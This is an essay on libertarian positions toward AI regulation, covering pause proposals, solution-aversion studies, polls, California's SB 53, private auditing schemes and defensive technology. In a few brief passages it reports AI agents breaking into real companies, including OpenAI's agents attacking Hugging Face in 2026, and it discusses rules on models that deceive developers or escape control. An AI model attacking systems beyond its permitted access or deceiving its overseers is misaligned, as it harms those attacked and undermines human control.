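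He preferred to build on guidelines that the Foresight Institute had begun drafting at a workshop in 1999, modeled on the Asilomar rules for DNA research. Developers would design self-copying machines so that they couldn't reproduce in the wild, and would share the most powerful tools only with people who had accepted the guidelines. Insurers could offer discounts to those who complied. The institute thought researchers would write better controls than poorly informed outsiders, but it left open whether voluntary controls would be enough. In the sixth draft, *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*, Jacobstein (2006) wrote that accepting responsibility for the risks was "not optional," but a voluntary code cannot compel anyone.

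Drexler and his co-authors had suggested a stricter arrangement in Foresight Institute's *Safety, Accidents, and Abuse*. Researchers could try any small experiment inside sealed laboratories, but manufacturers could build only approved products outside them. Reynolds later moved towards supporting faster research. According to Foresight Institute's *Reynolds advocates faster nano/AI R&D for safety reasons*, he argued that weapons usually arrive before the defences against them, as germ warfare came before antibiotics, and that faster research might shorten the dangerous period in between.

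Reynolds thought the real problem with nanotechnology was deliberate abuse, not accidents. If so, it makes sense for responsible people to stay ahead of the abusers. But Yudkowsky came to believe that advanced AI would kill whoever built it along with everyone else. In that case, nobody gains by building it first. Responsible people would still have reason to fear anyone who broke a ban, but obeying it wouldn't put them in more danger, because building the AI themselves wouldn't protect them.

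### From rushing AI to fearing it

In *Raised in Technophilia*, Yudkowsky (2008) described growing up believing that scientists and engineers were the heroes, and that the people who wanted to regulate them were either ignorant or protecting their own interests. He still thought this was largely right. He cited an estimate that slow drug approval by the US Food and Drug Administration prevented 5,000 casualties a year but caused between 20,000 and 120,000. People notice a child harmed by a bad drug but overlook what he called the "many silent deaths of regulation."

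Yudkowsky's confidence first weakened in 1997 or 1998, during an argument about nanotechnology. Other enthusiasts said defence would be easy, and some proposed impregnable walls made of a diamond-like material. Yudkowsky replied that diamond couldn't withstand a nuclear weapon and that attack had been easier than defence since 1945. By the end of the argument, he had realised that humanity's survival was at risk. He kept his plan to build AI as fast as possible, but his new reason was that AI should arrive before nanotechnology. *Raised in Technophilia* treats this as a mistake he fully recognised only later.

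This history makes it harder to dismiss Yudkowsky's later view as an ordinary fear of new things, since he came to it against his own inclinations. But it also shows how badly someone can misjudge the remedy for an extinction risk. He had wanted to speed up the technology he now fears most, and Reynolds cites a later analysis that found grey goo virtually impossible to start by accident and quite difficult to create on purpose.

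Yudkowsky founded LessWrong in 2009. The forum's surveys asked readers about their politics, and *2023 Survey Results* (2024) lists how many people took part each year:

| Survey | People who took part | Libertarian | Liberal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 1,090 | 32.3% | 34.5% |
| 2012 | 1,195 | 30.3% | 36.0% |
| 2014 | 1,503 | 25.2% | 27.7% |
| 2022 | 186 | 33.9% | 27.3% |
| 2023 | 558 | 25% | 32% |

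Libertarians were the largest group in only one of these five surveys, and *2022 Survey Results* shows that their lead that year came from 56 respondents. In 2014 they ranked behind social democrats and liberals. The respondents were volunteers, so small changes from year to year mean little. The surveys show that libertarians were a large minority among the forum's readers, but not how many of them wanted to regulate AI.

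### Why slowness can be a benefit

The 2023 LessWrong post that included Drake Thomas's example about dictatorship was a libertarian's attempt to explain why people who distrust government might ask it to regulate AI. Its author thought libertarians were probably a minority of those campaigning for such laws out of fear of extinction, and that they tended to be more pessimistic than the rest.

The post's argument starts from the claim that government fails in predictable ways. One of the most common results is delay, because permits and paperwork make research and business more expensive. Delay is normally harmful, but if artificial intelligence is likely to kill everyone within a few decades, delay helps by giving researchers more time to work out how to control it.

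The author didn't expect government tests to catch a dangerous AI, or officials to work out what values an AI should have. So greater distrust of officials is a reason to prefer a simple halt to detailed supervision.

This argument won't persuade rights-based libertarians. They need another reason, such as Soares's claim that AI companies owe payment in advance to everyone they endanger.

A consequentialist has to weigh the lives lost to a delay against the reduction in the risk of extinction. Roughly 60 million people die each year, out of a population of about 8 billion. Suppose advanced AI would prevent all these deaths. A year's delay would lead to 60 million deaths, or 0.75 per cent of everyone alive, so on a simple count of lives it would be worthwhile only if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. This assumption is the most favourable one for More's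 complaint about "serial extinction", because no invention is likely to prevent every death. If a year's delay instead led to 120,000 deaths, the highest of the FDA figures, it would only need to reduce the chance of extinction by about 0.0015 percentage points, or 1 in 67,000. Anyone who also counts future generations would accept a delay for a smaller reduction in risk.

### Yudkowsky's moratorium

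Yudkowsky reached a similar conclusion in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, an article for *Time* in March 2023. More than a thousand people had just signed an open letter asking companies to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. Yudkowsky thought six months was far too short. Getting from the first ideas about AI to the systems of 2023 had taken more than 60 years, and he thought making a superhuman AI safe could take at least half that long, or about 60 times the length of the proposed pause.

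He also thought trial and error would fail. If people get a superhuman AI wrong the first time, he wrote, "you do not get to learn from your mistakes, because you are dead." He and Soares later made the same case in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* says the only question that matters about the book is whether its central claim is correct.

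The *Time* article proposed a worldwide and indefinite ban on large training runs, the long computations that produce a new model. Governments would shut down the biggest groups of AI chips, track every chip sold and limit the computing power anyone could use for training. They would lower the limit as training methods became more efficient. Governments would not exempt their own armed forces, and would have to be willing to bomb a data centre that broke the rules. Yudkowsky hoped that researchers would use the time to find ways of making people more intelligent, so that those people could solve the technical problem.

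This proposal leaves little to the "solemn-looking bureaucratic committees" he had mocked in 2008, since officials would mostly be counting chips. It also avoids part of Reynolds's objection about concealment, because the largest training runs need huge buildings full of specialised chips and as much electricity as a city, which makes them easier to find than a homemade microscope. But that advantage shrinks as methods improve, and inspectors who began with a few giant data centres might end up checking much smaller computers. The prospect of wider inspections and the threat of air strikes give a libertarian good reason to weigh the danger of dictatorship as well as that of AI.

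### Mowshowitz and the Cato Institute

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz shares many libertarian complaints about government. He founded a think tank, Balsa Research, that campaigns to repeal the Jones Act, a shipping law that free-market economists have attacked for decades. But he supported SB 1047, the California AI safety bill that the American Enterprise Institute criticised.

In *AI #132 Part 2* (2025), Mowshowitz discussed an article against AI regulation by Peter Goettler, the head of the Cato Institute. Mowshowitz said that Cato's usual arguments against regulation were mostly correct in most contexts, but that Goettler hadn't named a particular rule or explained how it would do harm. One of Goettler's arguments was that rules based on a model's size favour big companies over newcomers. Mowshowitz replied that a rule applying only to the largest models wouldn't affect most newcomers. That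 is true of start-ups with small models, but a start-up that wanted to compete with the leaders would have to cross the threshold and bear the cost of complying.

Mowshowitz also distinguished between rules for powerful models and rules for particular uses, such as medical advice or hiring. People who fear extinction, he wrote, warn against regulating uses, while the investment firm a16z, which Marc Andreessen co-founded, prefers it. Rules about uses would make AI less helpful in everyday life without stopping anyone from building a dangerous system, so they would have the usual drawbacks of regulation and offer little safety to someone with his fears.

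Mowshowitz doesn't trust the American government to keep its promises. Discussing Bostrom's proposal to develop AI through widely owned companies under the rule of law, he pointed to the government's recent treatment of the chipmaker Intel and asked why anyone would trust a state not to seize the AI companies too. The same doubt applies to Yudkowsky's moratorium, because a government that breaks its word to companies might also exempt its army from a ban it enforced on everyone else.

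### Would a pause buy useful time?

Matthew Barnett, a researcher who studies AI progress, objected to the 2023 post even though he broadly shared its distrust of government. He thought the amount and quality of safety research mattered more than the number of years available for it. He would rather have 10 million researchers for 30 years than 10 researchers for 3,000 years. The larger group would do 300 million researcher-years of work and the smaller one 30,000, so the comparison shows that time isn't the only thing that matters, without ruling out that extra time has value.

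His historical example is stronger. He argued that if governments had halted chip production for a year in 2003, researchers would have learned almost nothing more about controlling AI, because they had nothing like today's systems to study. The halt would just have delayed everything by a year. He thought the same was probably true of 2013 and even 2018.

Barnett considered a pause on training large models the worst kind of delay because safety researchers would lose the chance to test their ideas on more capable systems. He also expected companies to catch up quickly once the pause ended.

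A simple model shows how complete the catch-up could be. Suppose a system's power is

power = C × E

Here C is the computing power a company uses for training and E is the efficiency of its methods. Both start at 1 and normally double each year, so after two years the best system has a power of 16. The table compares four possible rules, each lasting two years:

| Rule | Best legal system just before the rule ends | Best system companies can train afterwards |
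|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 16 |
| Training limit fixed at 1 | 4 | 16 |
| Training limit fixed at 1, no new chips | 4 | 4 |
| Training limit that falls as methods improve, no new chips | 1 | 4 |

Under the fixed limit alone, companies catch up fully as soon as they can finish a large training run, so the two-year pause causes almost no lasting delay. They also jump from 4 to 16 without building the systems in between, which researchers might have learned from. Stopping the supply of new chips leaves companies at the level they would otherwise have reached after one year, so it sets them back a year. Yudkowsky's falling limit holds systems at their starting level while the rule lasts, but companies still jump to 4 if it ends.

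The model overestimates the catch-up if companies need large training runs to discover better methods, because a pause would then slow E as well. Even so, Barnett's objection is strong against a short pause like the one in the open letter, though weaker against an indefinite moratorium, which companies can't wait out. But a 30-year moratorium would need governments to keep enforcing it through many changes of leader.

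Barnett saw more value in delaying the release of AI systems for mandatory safety evaluations, which would let researchers study a powerful model before the public could use it. The post expressed no faith in official evaluations, so the disagreement is partly about whether a regulator could do anything more skilful than prohibit. Barnett also expected delay to become more useful in future. By his reasoning, a pause in late 2026 would be more valuable than one in 2003, because researchers can now study AI agents that have broken into real companies.

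### Everyone's exception

Mowshowitz mocks people who hate regulation but want an exception for the one danger they worry about. He cites Matt Parlmer, who said he was usually wary of new safety rules but wanted a law requiring robots to carry the AI that controls them on board or be physically connected to it. Parlmer's concern was that a slow internet connection might let a household robot crush a toddler. Mowshowitz preferred designing robots to fail safely when they lose their connection.

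Critics can make the same joke about Mowshowitz and Yudkowsky. If every specialist's exception were accepted, someone could oppose regulation in general and still support most proposed regulations. The test for an exception is whether the remedies libertarians normally rely on would work. A lawsuit could make a robot's manufacturer pay and fix the fault, so Parlmer's case for a special rule is weak. Nobody could sue after human extinction, so someone who accepts Yudkowsky's prediction can make an exception for AI without making one for robots.

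But the test only covers what would happen if the danger were real. People once feared that grey goo would destroy the world too, and banning nanotechnology for that reason would have meant giving up its benefits to prevent a disaster that now looks unlikely. A libertarian who wants an exception for AI also has to show that extinction is likely enough to justify one.

### Why libertarian supporters of regulation are so pessimistic

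The post's author noticed that libertarians who wanted AI regulation were more pessimistic than other supporters. A reader pointed out that this could happen even if libertarians in general were no more pessimistic than anyone else. People who dislike regulation need a stronger reason to support it, so only the most pessimistic of them do. Statisticians call this kind of selection effect Berkson's bias.

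Imagine 100 libertarians and 100 other people. In each group, 40 people put the chance of extinction at 5 per cent, 30 at 20 per cent, 20 at 50 per cent and 10 at 90 per cent, an average of 27 per cent. Suppose the libertarians support regulation only if they put the chance at 50 per cent or more, while the others support it at 20 per cent or more. The 30 libertarians who support regulation have an average estimate of 63 per cent, compared with 42 per cent for the 60 supporters in the other group.

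Someone who hears that "even libertarians" want to stop AI should therefore remember the 70 who didn't join in. The 30 who did accepted a policy they would normally oppose, which suggests that their fear is sincere but doesn't make their estimates more accurate. Some of the 70 may still support narrower rules against misuse, which can be justified without a high chance of extinction.

The estimated chance of extinction also determines whether a delay could be justified. If advanced AI would prevent every death, a year's delay would have to cut that chance by at least 0.75 percentage points to be worthwhile. If the chance is 50 per cent, the delay would need to remove only about one sixty-seventh of it. But if it is 0.38 per cent, as the superforecasters estimate, even removing all of it would not be enough, unless one also counts the people who would never be born.

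## How political commitments shape beliefs about technological danger

Whether a libertarian makes an exception for AI depends largely on how likely he thinks a catastrophe is. But his politics may also affect that estimate. People have a motive to doubt a danger that would seem to justify laws they dislike, and to believe in one that would seem to justify laws they want.

### Solution aversion

Campbell and Kay (2014) argued in *Solution Aversion* that people often deny a problem because they dislike the proposed solution, even if the problem itself doesn't frighten them. In their best-known experiment, Republicans and Democrats read a statement that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees in the twenty-first century. They also read about a possible remedy, which for some was regulation, such as a carbon tax, and for others was a free-market approach, such as innovation in green technology.

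Duke Today's *Denying Problems When We Don't Like the Solutions* (2014) reports that 22 per cent of Republicans believed temperatures would rise at least as much as a statement claimed when the proposed remedy was regulation, compared with 55 per cent when it was the free market. Democrats' beliefs didn't change with the remedy.

Another experiment, about violent home break-ins, found the same tendency among liberals. When the proposed remedy was looser gun laws, people who favoured gun control were more likely to play down how often break-ins happened. Campbell explained that "the cure can be more immediately threatening than the problem."

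Duke Today describes three experiments with between 120 and 188 participants each, so the groups were small. If 60 Republicans took part in the climate experiment, 30 for each remedy, about 7 would have accepted the forecast in one group and 16 or 17 in the other. The remedy probably mattered, but with groups of that size, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 10 to 56 percentage points.

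Campbell said that a proposed solution should not logically affect anyone's belief in the problem. A solution doesn't change whether the problem exists, but it can reveal something about the person describing it. A householder has some reason to doubt a roofer who says the whole roof needs replacing, because the roofer would profit from the work. But the householder would be wrong to decide the roof is sound because he can't afford a new one. Republicans who read about a carbon tax may have trusted the forecast less because they disliked the tax, or because they guessed that the forecast came from political opponents.

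### How balanced information divided people

People can also divide over a technology before anyone has proposed a law. Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2008), in *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions*, tested this on 1,862 Americans in December 2006. They first measured each person's values on two scales. The scale from individualist to communitarian measured how far a person put individual freedom ahead of the group's needs. The scale from hierarchical to egalitarian measured how far a person accepted differences of rank and authority.

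About 1,500 people read only a short definition of nanotechnology. The other 350 or so also read one paragraph about its benefits, such as better medical treatments and cheaper energy, and one about its risks, such as particles that might be harmful to breathe and invisible devices that could spy on people. Everyone then rated the technology from 1 (the risks greatly outweigh the benefits) to 4 (the benefits greatly outweigh the risks).

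| Average rating | Definition only | Benefits and risks |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical individualists | 2.65 | 2.81 |
| Egalitarian individualists | 2.56 | 2.60 |
| Hierarchical communitarians | 2.63 | 2.47 |
| Egalitarian communitarians | 2.73 | 2.57 |
| Everyone | 2.66 | 2.65 |

The information barely changed the overall average because it had opposite effects on different people. Hierarchical individualists who had read it were more favourable than those who hadn't, while both kinds of communitarian were less favourable. Kahan and colleagues call this "cultural cognition," the tendency to fit factual beliefs about a risk to one's values. On their account, individualists play down technological dangers because accepting them would justify restrictions on markets, while communitarians and egalitarians accept such dangers more readily because they already distrust business.

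The effects were small. The largest was 0.16 on a scale with a range of 3, or about 5 per cent. The egalitarian individualists hardly differed. A libertarian who wants free markets but has little respect for traditional authority might belong to that group, so the experiment gives some evidence about individualists but much less about libertarians.

Findings about nanotechnology cast doubt on the hope that people will agree once they know more. Among people who had read only a definition of nanotechnology, 81 per cent of those already familiar with it thought its benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 47 per cent of the rest. This is probably because people who were already relaxed about risk, many of them individualists, were more likely to read about new technology. Those familiar with nanotechnology were also less worried about guns, mad cow disease and pornography, which reading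 about nanotechnology can't explain. The Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight* accuses commentators who concluded that knowledge had reassured people of confusing cause and effect.

According to the Pew Charitable Trusts (2009), about 80 per cent of participants had heard little or nothing about nanotechnology before the study, but 90 per cent had an opinion on whether its risks outweighed its benefits.

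### Changing the remedy

A later experiment came closer to testing solution aversion. In *Geoengineering and the Science Communication Environment*, Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and colleagues had about 1,500 Americans and 1,500 people in England judge an article on climate science. The article, which combined material from two real papers, said that carbon dioxide would stay in the atmosphere longer than scientists had thought, and that the planned limits on emissions wouldn't prevent disaster.

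Before seeing it, each person read one of three news stories. In one, scientists called for stricter limits on emissions. In another, they called for more investment in geoengineering, which means deliberately altering the Earth's environment to offset climate change, for example by spraying clouds to make them reflect more sunlight. The third was about paying for traffic lights.

Hierarchical individualists found a climate article more convincing after reading a story about geoengineering than after reading one about emissions limits, by 0.17 on the researchers' scale. Egalitarian communitarians, the group on the left, found it less convincing, by 0.20. The two groups therefore disagreed less when the remedy they read about was technological, and egalitarian communitarians accounted for about half of the change.

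People who read the geoengineering story were less divided than those who read about emissions limits, but about as divided as those who read about traffic lights, so an attractive remedy didn't remove the usual disagreement. The gap between the two groups' beliefs about the danger of climate change itself didn't vary significantly with the story they read. The stories also came with different pictures, including smokestacks in one and futuristic machines in another, which may have influenced readers as much as the remedies did.

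The study appeared in a journal as *Geoengineering and Climate Change Polarization* (2015). In *Does providing information on geoengineering reduce climate polarization* (2015), the climate blogger Skuce argued that the study's invented story bore no relation to mainstream scientific opinion on geoengineering, or even to what its advocates believed. His objection weakens the researchers' suggestion that telling people about geoengineering could make public debate more open-minded, because an honest account might be less appealing, but it doesn't refute the finding about how people responded to the story.

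*Geoengineering, moral hazard, and trust in climate science* describes a British experiment with more mixed results. A nationally representative sample answered questions about taxes on polluting energy and about their trust in climate science. Some first read a short introduction to ways of reflecting sunlight away from the Earth. The introduction made no difference to most people's answers, but it increased trust in climate science among conservatives who were asked about taxes first. The researcher took this as partial support for the theory that conservatives distrust climate science because they dislike regulation. The support is weak, since the effect appeared in only one political group and with only one question order. The experiment wasn't a repeat of Campbell and Kay's, so it doesn't count as a failed replication.

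### Libertarian moral psychology

Campbell and Kay compared Republicans with Democrats, and many Republicans aren't libertarians. Iyer, Koleva and colleagues (*Understanding Libertarian Morality*, 2012) studied 11,994 Americans who had identified as libertarian on a website offering psychological questionnaires. Compared with liberals and conservatives, they valued individual liberty more and every other moral principle less. They relied more on reasoning than on emotion, and they felt less connected to other people.

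The sample was large but not representative, since people usually found the site through a search engine or publicity about psychology. The researchers therefore didn't claim to know what share of all libertarians held a given belief. They also weren't studying beliefs about dangerous technology.

Even so, their results suggest why some warnings might not appeal to libertarians. The researchers sorted one set of participants into three groups by their moral concerns. In the group that cared most about liberty, 60 per cent called themselves libertarians. Its average concern about harm was 2.21 on a scale from 0 to 5, compared with 3.65 in a mostly liberal group and 3.26 in the third, where conservatives were the most numerous. An appeal to sympathy for possible victims may therefore move libertarians less than an argument that someone is violating those victims' rights.

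People who prefer to reason through a question can still be prone to solution aversion. Kahan and colleagues cite research suggesting that people who are good at analysing evidence often become more divided along cultural lines, because they are better at finding reasons for what their group believes. A libertarian could use the same skill to follow an unwelcome argument about extinction or to explain it away.

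Some of the apparent effect of ideology may also reflect differences between men and women. About 80 per cent of the libertarians were men, compared with 51 per cent of the liberals. Among participants in the nanotechnology experiment who had read only the definition, men gave an average rating of 2.81 and women 2.50. If libertarian men and women had the same views as other men and women, a group that was 80 per cent male would average 2.75, about 0.1 higher than an evenly split group. This difference is roughly as large as the effect the information had on individualists.

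### Polls on AI regulation

In June 2025 the Pew Research Center asked Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life made them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Half of Republicans and 51 per cent of Democrats were more concerned than excited. If dislike of regulation strongly affected beliefs about AI, one might expect Republicans to worry less than Democrats.

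The parties differed more over whether to trust the regulator. In another Pew survey that year, 54 per cent of Republicans had at least some trust in the United States to regulate AI effectively, compared with 36 per cent of Democrats. The parties' usual views on regulation would suggest the opposite. The most likely explanation is that a Republican was president, so the question may have measured trust in the administration more than trust in government.

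In 2025 Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a research group concerned with technology and national security, asked people whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, or develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules. Eighty per cent chose to keep the rules, and 9 per cent chose faster development. Among Democrats, 88 per cent chose to keep the rules, as did 79 per cent of Republicans.

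The wording made the rules easy to support because it described them as protecting safety and data, without mentioning licences, surveillance or prison sentences. A libertarian who wanted only laws against theft and fraud might have chosen them. Pew's question about daily life is also weak evidence of views about catastrophe, since someone could be concerned about lost jobs or fake videos. Both organisations asked their questions before July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

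None of these results isolates libertarians. Iyer and colleagues noted in 2012 that most major surveys, including Gallup's, didn't offer the label and made people place themselves on a scale from liberal to conservative. LessWrong's surveys count libertarians, but only among volunteers from one forum. Suppose libertarians were 10 per cent of Republicans and all of them preferred speed to rules. Gallup's figure of 79 per cent for Republicans would then mean that 88 per cent of other Republicans preferred the rules, the same as among Democrats. The poll is therefore compatible with libertarians either unanimously opposing the rules or strongly supporting them.

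### Disbelief and credulity about AI

These experiments make it plausible that distrust of the state leads some libertarians to underestimate the danger of AI. The best-known remedies are a worldwide ban, licences and government control of chips, and few policies would appeal less to a libertarian. Dean Ball's charge that many libertarians deny the risk may therefore be partly true.

Comfort with regulation could make other people too ready to believe in the danger. Someone who already thinks technology companies are too powerful has little reason to resist a forecast of catastrophe that would justify controlling them. The evidence for this is weaker, because Democrats in the climate experiment didn't believe the forecast any more when the remedy was regulation. But communitarians became warier of nanotechnology after reading a balanced account, and egalitarian communitarians found climate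 science more convincing after a call for emissions limits than after a call for geoengineering.

The pattern could also reverse if the proposed remedy changed. Officials might say, for example, that the only way to make AI safe was to give the armed forces sole control of it and end public oversight. Many people on the left who now accept the danger might then ask for better evidence, and some nationalists who now ask for it might stop.

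People can check whether their politics shape their beliefs about a danger by imagining a different remedy. A libertarian who rejects warnings about AI because nobody has seen an AI cause a catastrophe could ask whether he would demand as much evidence if the remedy were to abolish a regulator. For example, Broughel's claim that people died because golden rice was delayed depends on an estimate of what would have happened without the delay. A supporter of AI regulation could ask whether she would accept the same forecasts if they implied that governments should leave AI companies alone.

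### Why a motive doesn't settle the question

Libertarians may deny that a technology is dangerous only because they hate regulation, and their opponents may believe it is dangerous only because they want more government. Neither motive shows whether the danger is real, because a person can have a bad reason for a true belief.

A biased opinion may be worth very little, but it doesn't become evidence for the opposite view. A simple formula shows why:

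new odds = old odds × (a / b)

Here the odds are the chance that the danger is real divided by the chance that it isn't, a is the chance that someone would make a particular statement if the danger were real, and b is the chance that they would make it if it weren't.

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a danger is real, and a libertarian chosen at random denies it. If 90 in 100 libertarians would deny the danger whether or not it existed, the listener should still think the chance is 50 per cent. If 90 would deny it when it didn't exist but only 60 when it did, the odds that it is real fall from 1 to two thirds, or a 40 per cent chance. A denial should raise the listener's estimate only if libertarians deny real dangers more often than imaginary ones. The same reasoning applies to a supporter of regulation who says the danger is real. If she would say so in any case,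 her statement shouldn't change the listener's mind.

An opinion that goes against someone's politics can be stronger evidence than one that fits them. Suppose 40 in 100 libertarians would accept a danger if it were real, and 10 in 100 would if it weren't. If the odds that the danger is real start out even, and a randomly chosen libertarian accepts it, they rise to 4 to 1, or an 80 per cent chance. This doesn't hold if the libertarian was chosen for his opinion, and a campaigner can easily find one who is frightened. Ten libertarians who had all read the same book also wouldn't provide ten independent pieces of evidence.

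Researchers could test solution aversion directly by telling libertarians that an AI model might help someone make a dangerous virus. Half would read that the remedy was a federal licence, and half that it was to make developers pay for any harm. If the second group believed the warning more, the remedy had influenced their belief. Researchers would still have to test the model to find out whether the warning was true.

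## Proposals for limiting catastrophic risk with as little government as possible

Some libertarians accept that AI could cause a catastrophe but reject the best-known remedies, such as a federal licence or a worldwide ban, and have looked for ones that need less government. Companies could publish their safety plans, private auditors could do most of the inspecting, or donors could pay for defences against an attack. These ideas got some early tests in 2026.

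### Dean Ball's one exception

Dean Ball, the lead writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, published *Before Leviathan Wakes* in May 2026. In it he rejected new rules on algorithmic discrimination, pricing and addiction, along with taxes meant to protect jobs and any pause in development. He also wanted to repeal whole areas of existing law that hold back technologies such as robots and self-driving cars. The only new rules he accepted were against catastrophic misuse, such as an AI-assisted attack on hospitals, banks or power plants.

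Ball cited national defence and companies' inability to pay, but he thought the most important reason might be that security agencies would take an interest in AI models once the models could serve as weapons, whatever libertarians thought. He feared that officials would then keep the best models for themselves and a few people they trusted. That would give the government an unprecedented means of tyranny and deprive everyone else of the benefits. He thought libertarians who denied the danger would delay this only briefly, and would do better to help write rules that kept the state's role narrow.

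The economist Tyler Cowen had made a similar argument in March in *A simple model of AI governance*, on Marginal Revolution. He trusts private companies with powerful AI more than he trusts any administration, but he expects a government that feels it has no say to "lunge and take over the whole thing." He therefore wants "perpetual interference" that makes AI somewhat safer and gives officials some control, "and the feeling of control, but not too much control."

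This argument should interest even a libertarian who thinks regulators are useless, because it treats safety rules partly as a way of restraining the state. It depends on whether a little power satisfies officials or leads them to want more, and Higgs's ratchet suggests they will want more. A reader of Ball's essay worried that even a light review of new models could become full control under a later president. Ball could answer that a president who wants to seize control of AI already has export controls and emergency laws, so refusing to create a small safety office wouldn't stop him.

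### Disclosure in California

In 2024 Ball opposed SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed. Developers of AI models that cost more than $100 million to train would have had to write a safety plan, hire outside auditors and be able to shut the models down. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass deaths or of $500 million in damage. In 2025 Ball supported its successor, SB 53, which became law that September.

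Ball explained his thinking that month in a podcast interview with Robert Wiblin. He was impressed by new "reasoning" models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. He put the chance of superintelligence within 20 years at 80 to 90 per cent, and called AI-assisted bioweapons research an obvious threat. But he thought an early rule could steer the whole industry in a direction that would be hard to reverse. His example was open-source AI, meaning models that anyone can download and modify. He had entered the field to defend it, because it might spread power that would otherwise belong to a few enormous companies. He admitted that it might also be terrible. He thought governments should take only small steps until they knew more.

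Differences between the bills, as well as the danger, explain Ball's change of mind. SB 53 mainly requires disclosure. Companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than a set amount of computing power must publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. They must report serious incidents to the state and may not punish employees who warn of danger. The state can fine them up to $1 million per violation, but it can't stop them from training or releasing a model. Ball thought computing-power thresholds would become outdated and preferred to regulate companies, so the revenue test partly met his objection.

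Disclosure suits people who take the knowledge problem seriously because officials don't have to know how to make a model safe. Investors, insurers, customers and rival researchers can judge the company's own account. But the $1 million penalty is tiny for the largest companies, since a firm with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in that much in about ten minutes. Companies can also satisfy the law with documents that don't describe how they really make decisions. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic wrote one framework for SB 53 and kept its own safety policy alongside it, and he concludes that a company can submit one document for the law and follow another.

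The law's triggers are another weakness. MacCarthy and Beier (2026), in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, note that the break-ins of summer 2026 happened while companies were developing and testing unreleased models. A rule that applies only at release would have missed them. SB 53 does better, because it also requires large companies to send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally. But it counts losing control of a model as a serious incident only if someone dies or is injured. A separate clause covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely, except in tests designed to provoke such deception. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so a lawyer could argue that OpenAI had nothing to report.

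### Private auditors with a state licence

An auditor could check whether a company follows its published plan. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, developed the best-known version of this idea, which they call "regulatory markets." The government would choose an outcome, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and license private regulators that could achieve it. Every company in the industry would have to buy regulation from one of them. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government would withdraw the licence of any that missed the target.

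Officials set the goal and specialists work out how to reach it, which is a sensible division of work. It works best when accidents are common enough for the government to judge regulators by their safety records. Suppose the government will accept at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of an AI catastrophe each year, and a careless regulator lets the chance rise to 1 in 50. The careless regulator would still have about a 90 per cent chance of going five years without a catastrophe, against 99.5 per cent for one that met the target. The government would have to judge regulators in other ways, for example by planting faults in a model and seeing which regulators found them.

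Ball proposed a voluntary version in a 2025 paper, *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. A government commission would license private bodies to write safety standards for frontier models, the most capable AI systems at a given time, and to audit their developers every year. A developer that chose to join and passed its audit would gain protection from lawsuits over harm that customers caused by misusing its models. It would lose that protection if it behaved recklessly or deceived the auditor. The commission could revoke the licence of an auditor that ignored violations.

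Ball's scheme is voluntary for companies, but victims lose the ability to sue those that join. In Ball's example of a $5 trillion cyberattack, lawsuits could recover only a small part of the loss, so protection from them would weaken a company's incentives only a little. But if the damage were $10 billion, the company could pay all of it, so the protection would remove the whole incentive that liability gives it to prevent the harm. The audit would have to replace that incentive. A rights-based libertarian could object, as the neighbours of Duke Power's reactors did, that the state would be giving away other people's claims.

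In California, SB 813 proposed a similar scheme. Senator Jerry McNerney introduced the bill in 2025, and it carried over into 2026. An early version let the attorney general choose the private bodies and gave certified developers some protection in lawsuits over injuries and damaged property. The federal FRONTIER Act, a bill by Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, also relies on independent evaluators. In *Locked Down*, the policy writer Anton Leicht calls it the best idea in the current Congress.

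Auditors may go easy on the companies that pay them, as with the Boeing employees who approved parts of the 737 MAX. Suppose an auditor has five clients that each pay $20 million a year. Failing one client costs it $20 million, while passing a dangerous model costs it all $100 million if the government finds out and takes away its licence. Failing a dangerous model is therefore more profitable only if the chance of discovery is above 20 per cent. If one client supplies $80 million of the $100 million, the chance has to be above 80 per cent. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, so an auditor might well depend on one of them for most of its income. The government could reduce the problem by assigning auditors to companies at random, but companies could then no longer leave a bad auditor.

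In summer 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a single industry body modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that oversees American stockbrokers. David Sacks, the former White House adviser, called it a "DMV for AI," after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) quotes his complaint that the label "self-regulating" disguised a body that would report to the government and approve models before release. Competing auditors would answer part of this complaint, because a company could leave a slow auditor, but it could leave a strict one just as easily.

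### Paying for defence

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, would rather strengthen defences against attacks than restrict who may build what. In his 2023 essay "My techno-optimism," he proposed speeding up the development of technologies that favour defenders, an approach he calls "d/acc," for defensive acceleration. His examples include cleaner indoor air, better vaccines and software whose security can be checked by mathematical proof. He has put some of his own money into such work. In January 2026 he set aside 16,384 ether, then worth more than $40 million, largely for open and secure technology.

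Funding air filters through donations involves no coercion, and the filters remove natural viruses as well as engineered ones. But this is hard to do at scale, because much of the benefit goes to people who don't pay. Suppose a $2,000 filter would save a café $500 in sick leave and save its customers and their contacts $5,000. The owner won't buy it without help, but a $1,500 donation would make it worthwhile. At that rate, $40 million would equip about 27,000 cafés, and a large country has far more shops, schools and offices than that. Governments might therefore have to pay for most of the filters, as they do for national defence.

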